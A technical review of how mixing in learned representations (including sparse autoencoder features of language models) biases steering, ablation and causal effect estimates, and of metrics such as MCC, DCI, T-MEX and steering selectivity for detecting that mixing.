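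Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for steering vectors in language models. If an experiment shows that the output shifts with the strength of a vector, then the vector can be used to control behaviour. Researchers often go further and conclude that the model has an internal variable for honesty or refusal and that the vector is this variable. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a vector that moves several concepts at once would produce the same result.

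The side effects may not show up in the output either. Steering ẑ_1 lowers z_2 by 0.667, but y does not depend on z_2, so the drop does not affect y. A second output that depended on z_2 would fall.

To move z_1 alone, a researcher must add the first column of L, (1, 0.5), to the components, which changes y by exactly 2. A perfect probe for z_1 has different weights, (1.333, −0.667), which are the first row of L⁻¹. People often reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector, but in the running example this is worse than steering the mixed component ẑ_1, even though the probe has no error. Adding the probe's weights to the components moves the factors by (2.222, −1.778), so the other factor moves by 0.8 for every unit of z_1, compared with 0.5 when steering ẑ_1.

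A common alternative is to average the components over inputs where the concept is present, average them again where it is absent, and steer along the difference. When the factors are independent, this difference points along (1, 0.5), which is the right direction for z_1. When they are correlated, steering along the difference changes z_2 as well. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, inputs that differ by one unit in z_1 also differ by 0.8 in z_2 on average. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a set of texts in which the honest ones are also the formal ones, so one cannot tell from the data whether the vector represents honesty or formality. This error comes from the correlation and would occur even without mixing.

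Ablation has the same problem. Setting ẑ_2 to zero in the running example leaves the prediction 2.667ẑ_1, which equals 2.667z_1 + 1.333z_2. Its mean squared error is 2.22 and the variance of y is 4, so the share of variance explained drops from 100% to 44%. Ablation would therefore make the second component look important, although its factor has no effect on y. Refitting the last layer after removing ẑ_2 would raise the share to 80%, so much of the drop comes from keeping weights that were fitted with ẑ_2 present.

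The formula L⁻¹δ also assumes that the factors can take their new values. If the factors are never negative, z_2 cannot fall for an input with z = (1, 0), so steering ẑ_1 produces a combination of components that no input could produce. Training did not determine how the model responds to such a combination, and a real network, whose later layers are nonlinear, may respond quite differently from the prediction.

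### A component as a control for confounding

A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome. If a regression leaves it out, the estimated treatment effect includes some of the confounder's influence. When the confounder is in a text or an image, researchers may control for a learned representation of it instead.

Let the treatment be T = z_1 + ε, where ε is independent noise with variance 1, and let the outcome be θT + 2z_1 plus unrelated noise. The researcher wants θ. Let r be the variance of z_1 that the controls fail to explain. After the regression has removed everything the controls can predict, what remains of the treatment is the unexplained part of z_1 plus ε, and what remains of the confounding is twice the unexplained part of z_1. The bias in θ is the slope of one on the other:

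bias = 2r / (r + 1).

| Controls | Unexplained variance of z_1 (r) | Bias in θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| ẑ_2 alone | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| ẑ_1 alone | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Both components | 0 | 0 |

The first component, ẑ_1, has a correlation of 0.89 with the confounder, but a third of the bias remains after controlling for ẑ_1. This share is larger when the confounder determines more of the treatment. If ε has a variance of only 0.1, controlling for ẑ_1 reduces the bias from 1.82 to 1.33, so almost three quarters of it remains.

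Controlling for both components removes the bias, although each is still mixed. Together they determine z_1, so the regression can recover it by weighting them. Their coefficients, 2.667 and −1.333, are as hard to interpret as before, but a researcher who only wants θ can ignore them. Including the rest of the representation is often enough to remove the bias caused by a mixed control.

*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) gives a more general condition for estimates based on debiased machine learning, a method that combines flexible regressions. Replacing the original data with a representation causes bias only if the representation loses information that matters both for the outcome and for the representer, a function that determines how the estimate weights each observation. The representation could lose a lot of other information without causing bias. In the example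 above, z_1 matters for both the outcome and the representer, which depends on how T relates to z_1. Using ẑ_1 alone loses some information about z_1 and so biases the estimate.

Neither more data nor a doubly robust estimator shrinks this bias. A doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment and stays correct if either one is right. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that such estimators protect against errors in estimating the two models from a given representation, but not against a representation that has discarded part of the confounder. Both models use that representation, so the missing part makes both wrong.

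### More components than factors

For a sparse autoencoder, L probably has more rows than columns and therefore no inverse, so the formulas that use L⁻¹ need changing. Add a third component to the running example:

ẑ_3 = z_1 + z_2.

The three components are now redundant, because ẑ_1 + ẑ_2 − 1.5ẑ_3 is always zero. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1.5) to the coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged. Each of these sets predicts y perfectly:

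| Weight on ẑ_1 | Weight on ẑ_2 | Weight on ẑ_3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.667 | −1.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 |

The uniqueness that Lachapelle and colleagues assume in Proposition 2.4 no longer holds, and the data do not determine the coefficient of any one component. Software will still report coefficients, but its choice among the possible solutions depends on the penalty and gives no information about y. A very light penalty on squared weights selects (2.35, −1.65, 0.47), and a very light penalty on absolute weights selects the first row of the table.

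The ambiguity is worse for steering. Adding 1 to ẑ_1 while holding the other two fixed breaks the relation ẑ_1 + ẑ_2 = 1.5ẑ_3, so no change in the factors could produce this shift. The output changes by the model's weight on ẑ_1. Three models with the weights in the table would give the same output for every possible input, yet steering ẑ_1 would raise the output by 2.667 in one, by 4 in another, and not at all in the last.

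Adding 1 to a sparse autoencoder feature adds its decoder vector d to the layer's activations. If those activations are an invertible mixture Bz of the factors z, the factors change by B⁻¹d. This change does not depend on the encoder, which determines what makes the feature active, so steering a feature can change a different blend of factors from the one that activates it.

The remaining uses still work when components are redundant. A treatment still changes the components by Lτ, which for τ = (1, 0) is now (1, 0.5, 1). Controlling for all three components still removes the confounding. Controlling for any two would also remove it, because any two determine both factors. With all three as controls, the regression still gives a unique estimate of θ, although the coefficients on the controls are not unique.

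### When a component can replace a factor

Mixing biases some effect estimates and leaves others unchanged. Yao and colleagues explain this by treating learned components as measurements of hidden causal variables, much as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. A measurement model specifies which causal variables enter each component and through what function. It is *causally valid* for an estimand if replacing the causal variables with the components leaves the estimand unchanged. If g is the formula that turns data into the effect, the condition is g(z) = g(ẑ), where z is the causal variables and ẑ is the components.

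Under this definition, whether a component is valid depends on the estimand, so a representation can be valid as a set of controls but invalid as a treatment.

The definition also rules out some representations with no mixing at all. Suppose that z_2 = a·z_1 + e, with e independent of z_1, so that raising z_1 by one unit raises z_2 by a. Suppose too that the components are perfectly separated but have unknown scales, ẑ_1 = α_1z_1 and ẑ_2 = α_2z_2. The effect of ẑ_1 on ẑ_2 is then

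(α_2/α_1)·a.

Nothing in the components fixes α_1 or α_2, so the estimated effect can be any nonzero multiple of the true one, including a negative one, although a true effect of zero is still estimated as zero. Yao and colleagues conclude that estimating the effect in real units requires direct measurements of both the treatment and the outcome. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the unknown scales but not the unknown signs, and it gives an effect in standard deviations, which may not be what a doctor or an engineer needs. They also mention mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Invertible rescaling, even if nonlinear, leaves mutual information unchanged, but mutual information does not measure how much the outcome would change.

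The next table compares this scaling problem with mixing. In the separated representation, ẑ_1 = 3z_1 and ẑ_2 = z_2. The mixed representation is the one from the running example.

| Use of the component | True value | Separated, wrong scale | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a treatment with τ = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Joint coefficients for y | (2, 0) | (0.667, 0) | (2.667, −1.333) |
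| Movement of the factors when adding 1 to the first component | (1, 0) | (0.333, 0) | (1.333, −0.667) |
| Bias in θ, controlling for the first component alone | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Bias in θ, controlling for both components | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong scale never produces an effect where there is none, but mixing puts numbers where zeros belong.

The bottom row holds for any invertible mixing of a valid set of controls. Yao and colleagues prove this from the standard adjustment formula, in which C stands for the controls:

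E[Y | do(T=t)] = E_C[ E(Y | C, T=t) ].

The inner average is over cases with the same value of C. If Ĉ = h(C) and h is invertible, two cases have the same Ĉ exactly when they have the same C. Grouping by Ĉ therefore gives the same groups as grouping by C, so the averages within them and the overall result are also the same, even if the controls are mixed with one another.

This is true of the formula, but a particular regression may not achieve it. An ordinary linear regression on all the components is enough when the mixing is linear, but may not be when h is nonlinear. For example, if z_1 is normally distributed and the only control is z_1³, which determines z_1 exactly, a linear regression leaves r = 0.4 and a bias of 0.57. A flexible regression that could fit the cube root would remove the bias.

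The other condition is that the mixture contains nothing from outside the valid set. Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which a hidden variable Z_1 confounds the effect of Z_4 on Z_5. Two more hidden variables, Z_2 and Z_3, are consequences of the outcome Z_5. A well-trained model learned a component that measured Z_1 almost perfectly, and controlling for it gave a good estimate of the effect. They then added 0.2Z_2 − 0.1Z_3 to this component. It still explained 94% of the variance in Z_1, but controlling for it now gave a biased estimate.

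Under the simulation's equations, the true effect is 1. If the component equals Z_1 before the corruption, controlling for the corrupted version gives an estimate of 0.83. If it equals −Z_1, which is an equally good measurement, the same corruption gives 1.22. Including the rest of the representation helped in the running example but does not help here. Controlling for all three hidden variables gives 0.5, because two of them are consequences of the outcome, and controlling for those distorts the estimate. A researcher can leave those two out only if the components are separated.

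The same rule holds for instruments. Yao and colleagues show that an invertible function of a valid instrument is still a valid instrument, so rescaling it does no harm. Mixing it with a confounder makes it invalid. *Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (2026) separates the information in genetic variants used as instruments into a part that is a valid instrument and a part that reflects hidden confounders. Controlling for the confounded part makes the estimate more precise if the separation is perfect. Otherwise, that part can become a collider, a variable that both the instrument and the confounder influence. Among people with the same value of the collider, a high value of the instrument implies a low value of the confounder, so controlling for the collider creates a correlation between the two.

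To illustrate this with the running example, let z_1 now be the instrument and z_2 the confounder, with T = z_1 + z_2 plus noise and an outcome of θT + z_2 plus noise. If the components are separated, the bias is zero whether or not the researcher controls for z_2. If they are mixed, using ẑ_1 as the instrument gives a bias of 0.33, because ẑ_1 contains some of the confounder. Also controlling for ẑ_2, which seems cautious, changes the bias to −1.

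## Measuring mixing when the true factors are known

Researchers who generate their own data, or who label the concepts in a dataset, know the value of each factor for every input and can check the components against it. Most summarise the check in a single score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors from data, drawn from causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. Newer work such as *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark built from simulations, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC and R². Both scores can be close to 1 even when every component is mixed.

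### R² and MCC

The linear R² of factor j is the share of its variance that a weighted sum of all the components can predict:

R²_j = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / Var(z_j).

Studies usually report linear R² averaged over factors. The running example scores 1.0, as does any other invertible linear mixing, so linear R² cannot detect this kind of mixing. It does test the bias formulas' assumption that the components contain all the factors in linear form. If each component were the cube of one normally distributed factor, R² would fall to 0.6.

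MCC matches each factor with a different component and averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_j |corr(z_j, ẑ_π(j))|.

Here d is the number of factors and π is the matching that makes the sum as large as possible. Reordering the learned components, flipping their signs or rescaling them does not change MCC. With rank correlations, applying an increasing or decreasing function to a single factor does not change it either. In the running example, ẑ_1 has a correlation of 1/√1.25 = 0.894 with z_1 and 0.447 with z_2. The correlations for ẑ_2 are the same with z_1 and z_2 swapped, so MCC is 0.894.

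Arbitrary axes would score about as well. Rotating two independent factors of equal variance by a random angle gives an average MCC of 0.90, and no rotation scores below 0.707. MCC also barely falls when the mixing is slight. If each component contained 0.1 units of the other factor instead of 0.5, MCC would be 0.995, but a treatment that changed only one factor would still appear to change the other by a tenth as much.

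### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, compute the three scores as follows.

1. Train a probe to predict each factor from all the components. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's error.
2. Record how important component i is for predicting factor j, and scale these importances so that they add up to 1 for each factor. For a linear probe, the importance can be the absolute weight.
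3. For each component, convert its importances into shares P_ij that add up to 1 across factors, and compute D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_d P_ij. This is 1 if the component matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all d. Disentanglement, D, is the average of D_i, weighted by each component's total importance.
4. Completeness, C, applies the same formula to each factor's importances across components. It is 1 if a single component is enough to predict each factor.

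In the running example, the weights for predicting z_1 are 1.333 and −0.667, so the importances are 2/3 and 1/3. This gives D = C = 0.082, with an informativeness of 1. If the leak were 0.1 instead of 0.5, D would be 0.56, so D falls much faster than MCC as the leak grows. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that this penalty is too severe and gives an example that meets the paper's own criterion for disentanglement but scores only 0.6. For effect estimates the severity is reasonable, because small leaks from several factors can add up.

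DCI scores depend heavily on the probe, so two scores are comparable only if their probes are the same. Eastwood and colleagues mixed the seven labelled factors of a set of robot-arm images almost evenly, which should give D = C = 0. With neural-network probes, they measured D = 0.13, C = 0.22 and an informativeness of 1.0, so in practice the 0.082 of the running example would be hard to tell from complete mixing. The raw pixels of the same images had D = 0.22 with neural networks but 0.84 with random forests, higher than any learned representation in the comparison. A forest can split on any of thousands of pixels, and some may happen to respond mainly to one factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses gradient-boosted trees instead, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test points.

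DCI can also give a low score to the wrong component, because the importances of a linear probe come from L⁻¹, not L. Suppose ẑ_1 = z_1 and ẑ_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2. Only ẑ_2 is mixed. But predicting z_2 requires subtracting half of ẑ_1 from ẑ_2, so ẑ_1 is important for both factors and ẑ_2 for only one. As a result, the pure component ẑ_1 gets a D_i of about 0.2, and the mixed component ẑ_2 gets 1. D for the whole representation is still well below 1, but D_i is not a reliable way to choose a clean component.

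Averaging can also hide a mixed pair. If a representation has the two components of the running example and eight others that each equal a different independent factor, MCC is 0.98 and D is 0.94. Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models on images in which an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. In the model with the best DCI score, two components still mixed size and angle.

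### T-MEX

The test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX) counts unexpected links between factors and components, as well as expected links that are missing. Yao and colleagues compute it in four steps.

1. Write down a table V with a 1 wherever a component should depend on a factor and a 0 everywhere else.
2. For each factor z_i and component ẑ_j, test whether ẑ_j is independent of z_i once all the other factors are held fixed.
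3. Fill in a second table, W, with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence and a 0 everywhere else.
4. Count the cells in which V and W differ. Zero is the best score.

The running example needs four tests, one for each pair of component and factor. Each component should depend on one factor but depends on both, so with enough data all four tests reject independence. Two of these dependencies are unwanted, so T-MEX is 2. Transforming a single factor does not change the score, even if the transformation loses information, such as by keeping only the factor's sign.

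A correct representation will not always score zero. If each test wrongly reports a link with probability at most α and detects a real one with probability at least β (its power), the expected score is at most

α × (number of absent links) + (1 − β) × (number of expected links).

With two absent links, α = 0.05 and perfect power, the bound is 0.1. With ten factors and ten components, there are 90 absent links, and the bound is 4.5 at the same α and power. Yao and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni–Holm correction when many tests use the same data. It keeps the chance of any false link below α by requiring stronger evidence for each link, but this also lowers power.

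Low power is the more serious problem when looking for mixing, because each unwanted link that a test misses improves the score. If the tests in the running example detected each unwanted link only 30% of the time but always found the expected ones, the average score would be 0.6 instead of 2. No valid test of conditional independence has power against every kind of dependence. The test Yao and colleagues use checks whether knowing a factor changes a component's predicted average, so it would miss a factor that changes only the component's spread. A large sample creates the opposite problem, because a leak of 0.01 then counts as much as a leak of 0.5.

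Yao and colleagues compared T-MEX with R² in the simulation described earlier, where they added small amounts of two other variables to a component that measured a confounder. They used 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each, and computed R² from that single component instead of the whole representation.

| Component | T-MEX | R² for the confounder | R² for the two other variables |
|---|---|---|---|
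| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Well trained, then contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

The well-trained component predicted the other two variables well without containing either, because the confounder influences both. Mixing those variables into the component lowered its R² for both, so R² would have wrongly indicated that the contaminated component had less leakage. T-MEX correctly ranked the well-trained component as better.

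An algorithm can find the correct causal graph even when variables are mixed, so finding it can't replace these tests. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 systems of three causal variables, with one component that mixed the first two. A standard algorithm for inferring causal graphs from data still found the correct graph in 77% of them.

### When the factors are correlated

Suppose z_1 and z_2 in the running example have a correlation of ρ, while the mixing matrix stays the same. The correlation between each factor and its matched component, and therefore MCC, becomes

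MCC = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.9, the first component's correlation with z_1 is 1.45/√2.15 = 0.989, and its correlation with z_2, the factor it should not contain, is 0.955. Each component still contains half a unit of the wrong factor, but the two factors are now so strongly correlated that any mix of them with positive weights correlates strongly with both.

Joshi and colleagues derive this formula for a general leak and conclude that MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. That is true of their symmetric example but not of all linear mixing. In the 45-degree rotation, the second component is proportional to the difference between the factors, which becomes nearly uncorrelated with each factor as ρ approaches 1. A correlation of 0.9 between the factors lowers MCC in this case from 0.71 to 0.60. Correlation between factors can therefore distort MCC in either direction.

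The next table gives the value each measure would have with unlimited data, linear weights for DCI, and error-free tests for T-MEX.

| Representation | Linear R² | MCC | D | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per component | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube of one normal factor per component | 0.6 | 0.775 | 1 | 0 |
| Running example, independent factors | 1 | 0.894 | 0.082 | 2 |
| Running example, factors correlated at 0.9 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.082 | 2 |
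| 45-degree rotation, independent factors | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 2 |
| 45-degree rotation, factors correlated at 0.9 | 1 | 0.599 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation does not change T-MEX here because the tests hold the other factor fixed. But at ρ = 0.9, fixing z_1 leaves only 19% of the variance of z_2, so a study needs about five times as many samples to measure the leak as precisely as it would if the factors were uncorrelated.

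Almudévar and Ortega (2024) argue in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that a partly mixed representation should score higher as the factors become more dependent. In their example, a component for a fruit's shape also responds to colour. Since banana-shaped fruits are usually yellow, most of what the component reveals is still about shape. Almudévar and Ortega propose two scores based on mutual information. Minimality is the share of a component's information that concerns its factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the component captures. In their simulation, with four factors of five categories each, DCI hardly changed as the factors became more dependent. They count this as a failure, whereas Joshi and colleagues require a score to stay stable when the dependence between factors changes.

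The two positions apply to different tasks. The correlation between shape and colour helps in predicting shape from the component, but not in estimating a treatment's effect on shape, because a treatment that changes only colour moves the component by the same amount however strongly shape and colour were correlated in the data. A mixing score used to judge such an estimate must therefore ignore the correlation.

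### Stress tests of the measures

Joshi and colleagues tested the measures on representations that they constructed from known factors instead of training a model, so any wrong score was the fault of the measure. Most experiments used 1,000 samples and five factors, and averaged over five random seeds. The factors came in four classes:

- independent factors;
- correlated factors;
- factors of which one is a function of another, such as z_2 = z_1³;
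- factors of which one depends on several others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance.

The measures were checked for four desired properties. A score should not change with the correlation between factors. It should fall when a representation loses an independent factor, but not when the representation loses a redundant one. It should stay the same when the representation gains components without separating the factors any better or worse, and it should be near zero for random numbers. None of the measures had all four.

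| Constructed representation | Example | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| One rescaled factor per component | (2z_1, −z_2) | D drops below 1 if one factor is a function of another |
| One nonlinear function of a factor per component | (z_1³, tanh z_2) | Rank-based MCC and D stay stable |
| Linearly entangled | (z_1 + 0.5z_2, 0.5z_1 + z_2) | MCC reaches 0.97 under correlation |
| Too few components | (z_1) | MCC is 1.0 even with nine of ten factors missing |
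| Extra rescaled copies | (1.3z_1, −0.7z_2, 0.9z_1) | All measures stay stable |
| Extra nonlinear blends | (tanh z_1, z_2³, z_1z_2) | R² collapses as components are added |
| More components than factors, linearly entangled | Four different blends of z_1 and z_2 | D rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Each factor spread over several components | (sin z_1, cos z_1, sin z_2, cos z_2) | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 |
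| Random numbers | Noise | MCC reaches 0.83 |

For the linearly entangled representation, D was close to zero at almost every setting. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a false negative because the representation has lost no information, but a low score is correct for someone who wants to use a single component. However, D alone cannot distinguish thorough mixing from missing information, whereas linear R² can.

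They varied entanglement through the condition number of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch, and treated a value of 1 as no mixing, but the condition number doesn't reliably measure mixing. The 45-degree rotation mixes the factors completely, yet its condition number is 1. A matrix that only rescales one factor by 50 has a condition number of 50 without mixing any factors.

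The results for missing factors are less clear. MCC scores only the matched pairs, so missing factors don't lower it. Joshi and colleagues prove that D also tends towards 1 when factors are missing, because a factor that nothing predicts has no importance and drops out of the average. Yet in one of their experiments D declined steadily as they removed factors. Normalisation may explain the conflict, since Eastwood and colleagues' version gives every factor equal weight, including one that the probe can predict only from noise. R² fell in proportion to the number of independent factors removed. It correctly stayed near 1 when the missing factor was the cube of another, but no measure detected the redundancy when several other factors jointly determined the missing one.

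Redundancy causes a particular problem for T-MEX. In the circuit, any three of temperature, resistance, current and voltage determine the fourth. When the tests hold three fixed, the fourth cannot vary, so the tests find no links. As a result, a perfect representation and a thoroughly mixed one both score 4.

Extra components raise the scores of mixed representations because each factor has more candidates to match. Suppose ten components are weighted sums of two independent factors, with directions spaced evenly 18 degrees apart. Some component must lie within 9 degrees of each factor, so MCC is at least 0.988, although at least eight of the ten are mixed. *CausalVerse* handles surplus components with an "over-complete MCC", which keeps only the components that best match the factors and so does not measure mixing in the rest. Joshi and colleagues found that D also rose for mixed representations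 with extra components, from 0.42 with 1.5 components per factor to 0.80 with ten. These increases matter for sparse autoencoders, which usually have many more features than a researcher has labelled concepts.

Random representations can also score well on MCC. With m unrelated components and n samples, the best correlation with a given factor is roughly √(2 log m / n) by chance. Joshi and colleagues found that pure noise scored 0.83 when m was half of n, and they advise distrusting MCC whenever m exceeds a tenth of n. By their formula, however, the ratio m/n alone is a poor guide. When m is half of n, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 components and 20 samples but only 0.11 for 500 components and 1,000 samples. It gives 0.20 for 4,096 components and 400 samples, even though there are about ten times as many components as samples. R² for noise stayed near zero at every size tested, because they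 computed it on held-out data.

### Which scores to report

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is a sound way to check whether a representation has kept the factors, but linear R² cannot show whether any one component is usable. A study that will interpret single components should report linear R², D and T-MEX, and list the size of each leak.

1. Remove any factor that the others determine exactly. Use one part of the data to match components to factors and the rest to compute the scores.
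2. Compute linear R² on held-out data, using all the components to predict each factor.
3. Compute D, and name the probe. Joshi and colleagues found that it needs at least about 500 samples to settle, whereas MCC often needs only 100.
4. Compute T-MEX with a correction for multiple tests, and report the sample size.
5. Regress each component on all the factors together. The coefficients estimate that component's row of L, and therefore the leaks. In the running example they are 1 and 0.5 for ẑ_1, whether or not the factors are correlated. Regressing ẑ_1 on z_1 alone would give 1.45 at a correlation of 0.9.
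6. Repeat the calculations for two baselines with the same numbers of components and samples. One is random noise, which shows what each score would be with no information. The other multiplies the true factors by a random matrix (a rotation, if there are as many components as factors), which shows what each score would be with all the information but arbitrary axes.

If a study also reports MCC, it should compare the score with the second baseline.

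| Linear R² | D | Unwanted links in T-MEX | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | None | One factor per component, up to order and scale |
| Near 1 | Low | Several | Linear entanglement |
| Near 1 | High | Several | Small leaks, a few mixed components among many clean ones, or a D inflated by surplus components |
| Low, but near 1 with a nonlinear regression | Near 1 | None | Each component is a nonlinear function of one factor |
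| Low, but near 1 with a nonlinear regression | Low | Several | Nonlinear mixing |
| Low with either regression | Any | Any | Some factors are missing or very noisy |

In the third case the regression coefficients show which explanation applies.

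## Testing for mixing by intervening on the model

Scores such as MCC and D compare components with labels, so they describe what a component responds to. To steer a model, one needs to know what changing a component does. The direct test is to change one component, run the rest of the model, and measure every concept, including those that should stay the same.

### How to run the test

1. Choose one component for each concept, using data set aside for this purpose.
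2. Set that component to a new value and pass the edited activations through the rest of the model.
3. Repeat at several strengths.
4. Read every concept from a later layer with its own probe, and record how far the edit moved it.
5. Compare the intended change with the unintended ones.

The edit needs care because an SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly. Let h be the layer's activations, f the feature values, D the decoder matrix and b a constant. What the SAE misses is the reconstruction error e = h − (Df + b). Writing back only the edited reconstruction would delete e, and the measured effect would combine the steering with that deletion. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error:

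h′ = Df′ + b + e = h + D(f′ − f).

If only feature i changes, from f_i to c, this adds only (c − f_i) times that feature's decoder vector to h. An edit that changes no feature returns h exactly, which is a quick check on the code. The correction can be large. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the main experiment of this kind, one type of SAE explained only 78% of the variance of a model's activations, so writing back its reconstruction would have removed the other 22% before any steering.

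Shi and colleagues point out that an intervention needs to be tested at more than one strength, because the balance between intended and unintended effects can change with strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect and found that they generally grow with the intended effect. It is therefore best to compare two components at strengths that shift their own concepts by the same amount.

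The probes should be trained on unedited activations and kept fixed while the steering strength varies. For most studies, log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a better measure than probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength grows, so the same increase in strength changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

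Let S_ij be the change in concept j when a researcher steers the component chosen for concept i. Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

selectivity of component i = |S_ii| / Σ_j≠i |S_ij|
independence of concept i = |S_ii| / Σ_j≠i |S_ji|

Selectivity is high if the component changes little besides its own concept. Independence is high if the components chosen for other concepts have little effect on that concept. Both sums exclude other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative.

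In the running example, adding 1 to ẑ_1 moves the factors by (1.333, −0.667), which gives a selectivity of 2. By symmetry, all the other scores are also 2. Unmixed components have no side effects, so their scores are infinite. Each additional concept adds a term to the sum, so scores from studies with different numbers of concepts are not directly comparable.

### Good correlational scores, unselective steering

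Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, as strongly as they liked in the training data by oversampling some combinations. The test set had no such correlations.

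The experiments used several kinds of SAE, trained on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. ReLU SAEs are the standard kind, and Top-K SAEs keep only the k largest feature values for each input. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts, and sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of sentences. Supervised probes served as an upper reference.

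Every kind of SAE scored high on most correlational metrics, including disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness (which is high when even a simple probe predicts well). Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. Spreading concepts over features also lowered MCC, which allows only one feature per concept. The supervised probes had higher MCC than the SAEs until the training correlation reached about 0.9.

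Steering a feature moved its intended concept but also many unrelated ones, although Mueller and colleagues had expected selective steering from these scores. They thought that if steering failed, it would be because it was too weak to move the intended concept. They set the best-correlated feature for each concept to five times its highest value in the training data and measured all concepts with probes on the final layer. The table gives the mean scores at two levels of training correlation.

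| SAE | Training correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

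These numbers are far lower than the running example's 2 because their sums have more terms. The four concepts have eleven values between them, eight of which do not concern sentiment. A sentiment feature with a selectivity of 0.29 therefore has an average side effect 43% as large as its intended effect, compared with 50% in the running example. At 0.84, the best mean in the table, the average side effect is 15% as large. Some individual features did better, with selectivity up to 1.29 and independence up to 1.67. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect, lowering the selectivity of Top-K features in Pythia but raising it in Gemma.

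The sentences are artificial, the models are small, and there are only four categorical concepts. But side effects are also common in larger models with realistic prompts. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or refusal, and had another model score the written answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. They steered along differences of averages instead of SAE features, so their study doesn't measure how often SAE features cause side effects.

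### Additive effects do not imply separate concepts

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. If the features do not interact, the joint effect on a concept equals the sum of the two separate effects. They tested this for science and positive sentiment at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 for every SAE.

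Additivity is a test of linearity, so linear mixing passes it by definition. In the running example, adding 1 to both components moves the factors by (0.667, 0.667), which is exactly the sum of the separate movements, (1.333, −0.667) and (−0.667, 1.333). The effects add in this way for every invertible L, including the 45-degree rotation, where the mixing is complete. Additive effects therefore don't show that each feature affects only its own concept. Selectivity doesn't guarantee additivity either, because a component might have no effect on a concept by itself and still change how strongly another component moves it.

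Part of the additivity also comes from the experiment's design. Both models have residual connections, which carry a vector added at one layer forward to the last. A linear probe on the last layer takes a weighted sum of its activations, so this part of the effect is additive whatever the vectors represent. The argument is stronger for sparse shift autoencoders because they work on the same final layer as the probe, so there is no later layer that could make two edits interact.

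Someone who has measured the whole matrix S can still use additivity to cancel side effects. In the running example, steering ẑ_2 half as strongly as ẑ_1 moves only z_1.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

D's failure to predict selectivity needs explaining, because D would have succeeded in the simplest case, where there are as many components as factors and the mixing is linear. In that case, a probe for factor j gives component i the weight (L⁻¹)_ji, and steering component i by one unit moves factor j by the same amount. So a component that matters for predicting only one factor also moves only that factor.

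This link does not hold for SAEs, because the D score depends on what activates a feature, while steering the feature can change a different blend of concepts. Surplus features can also inflate D.

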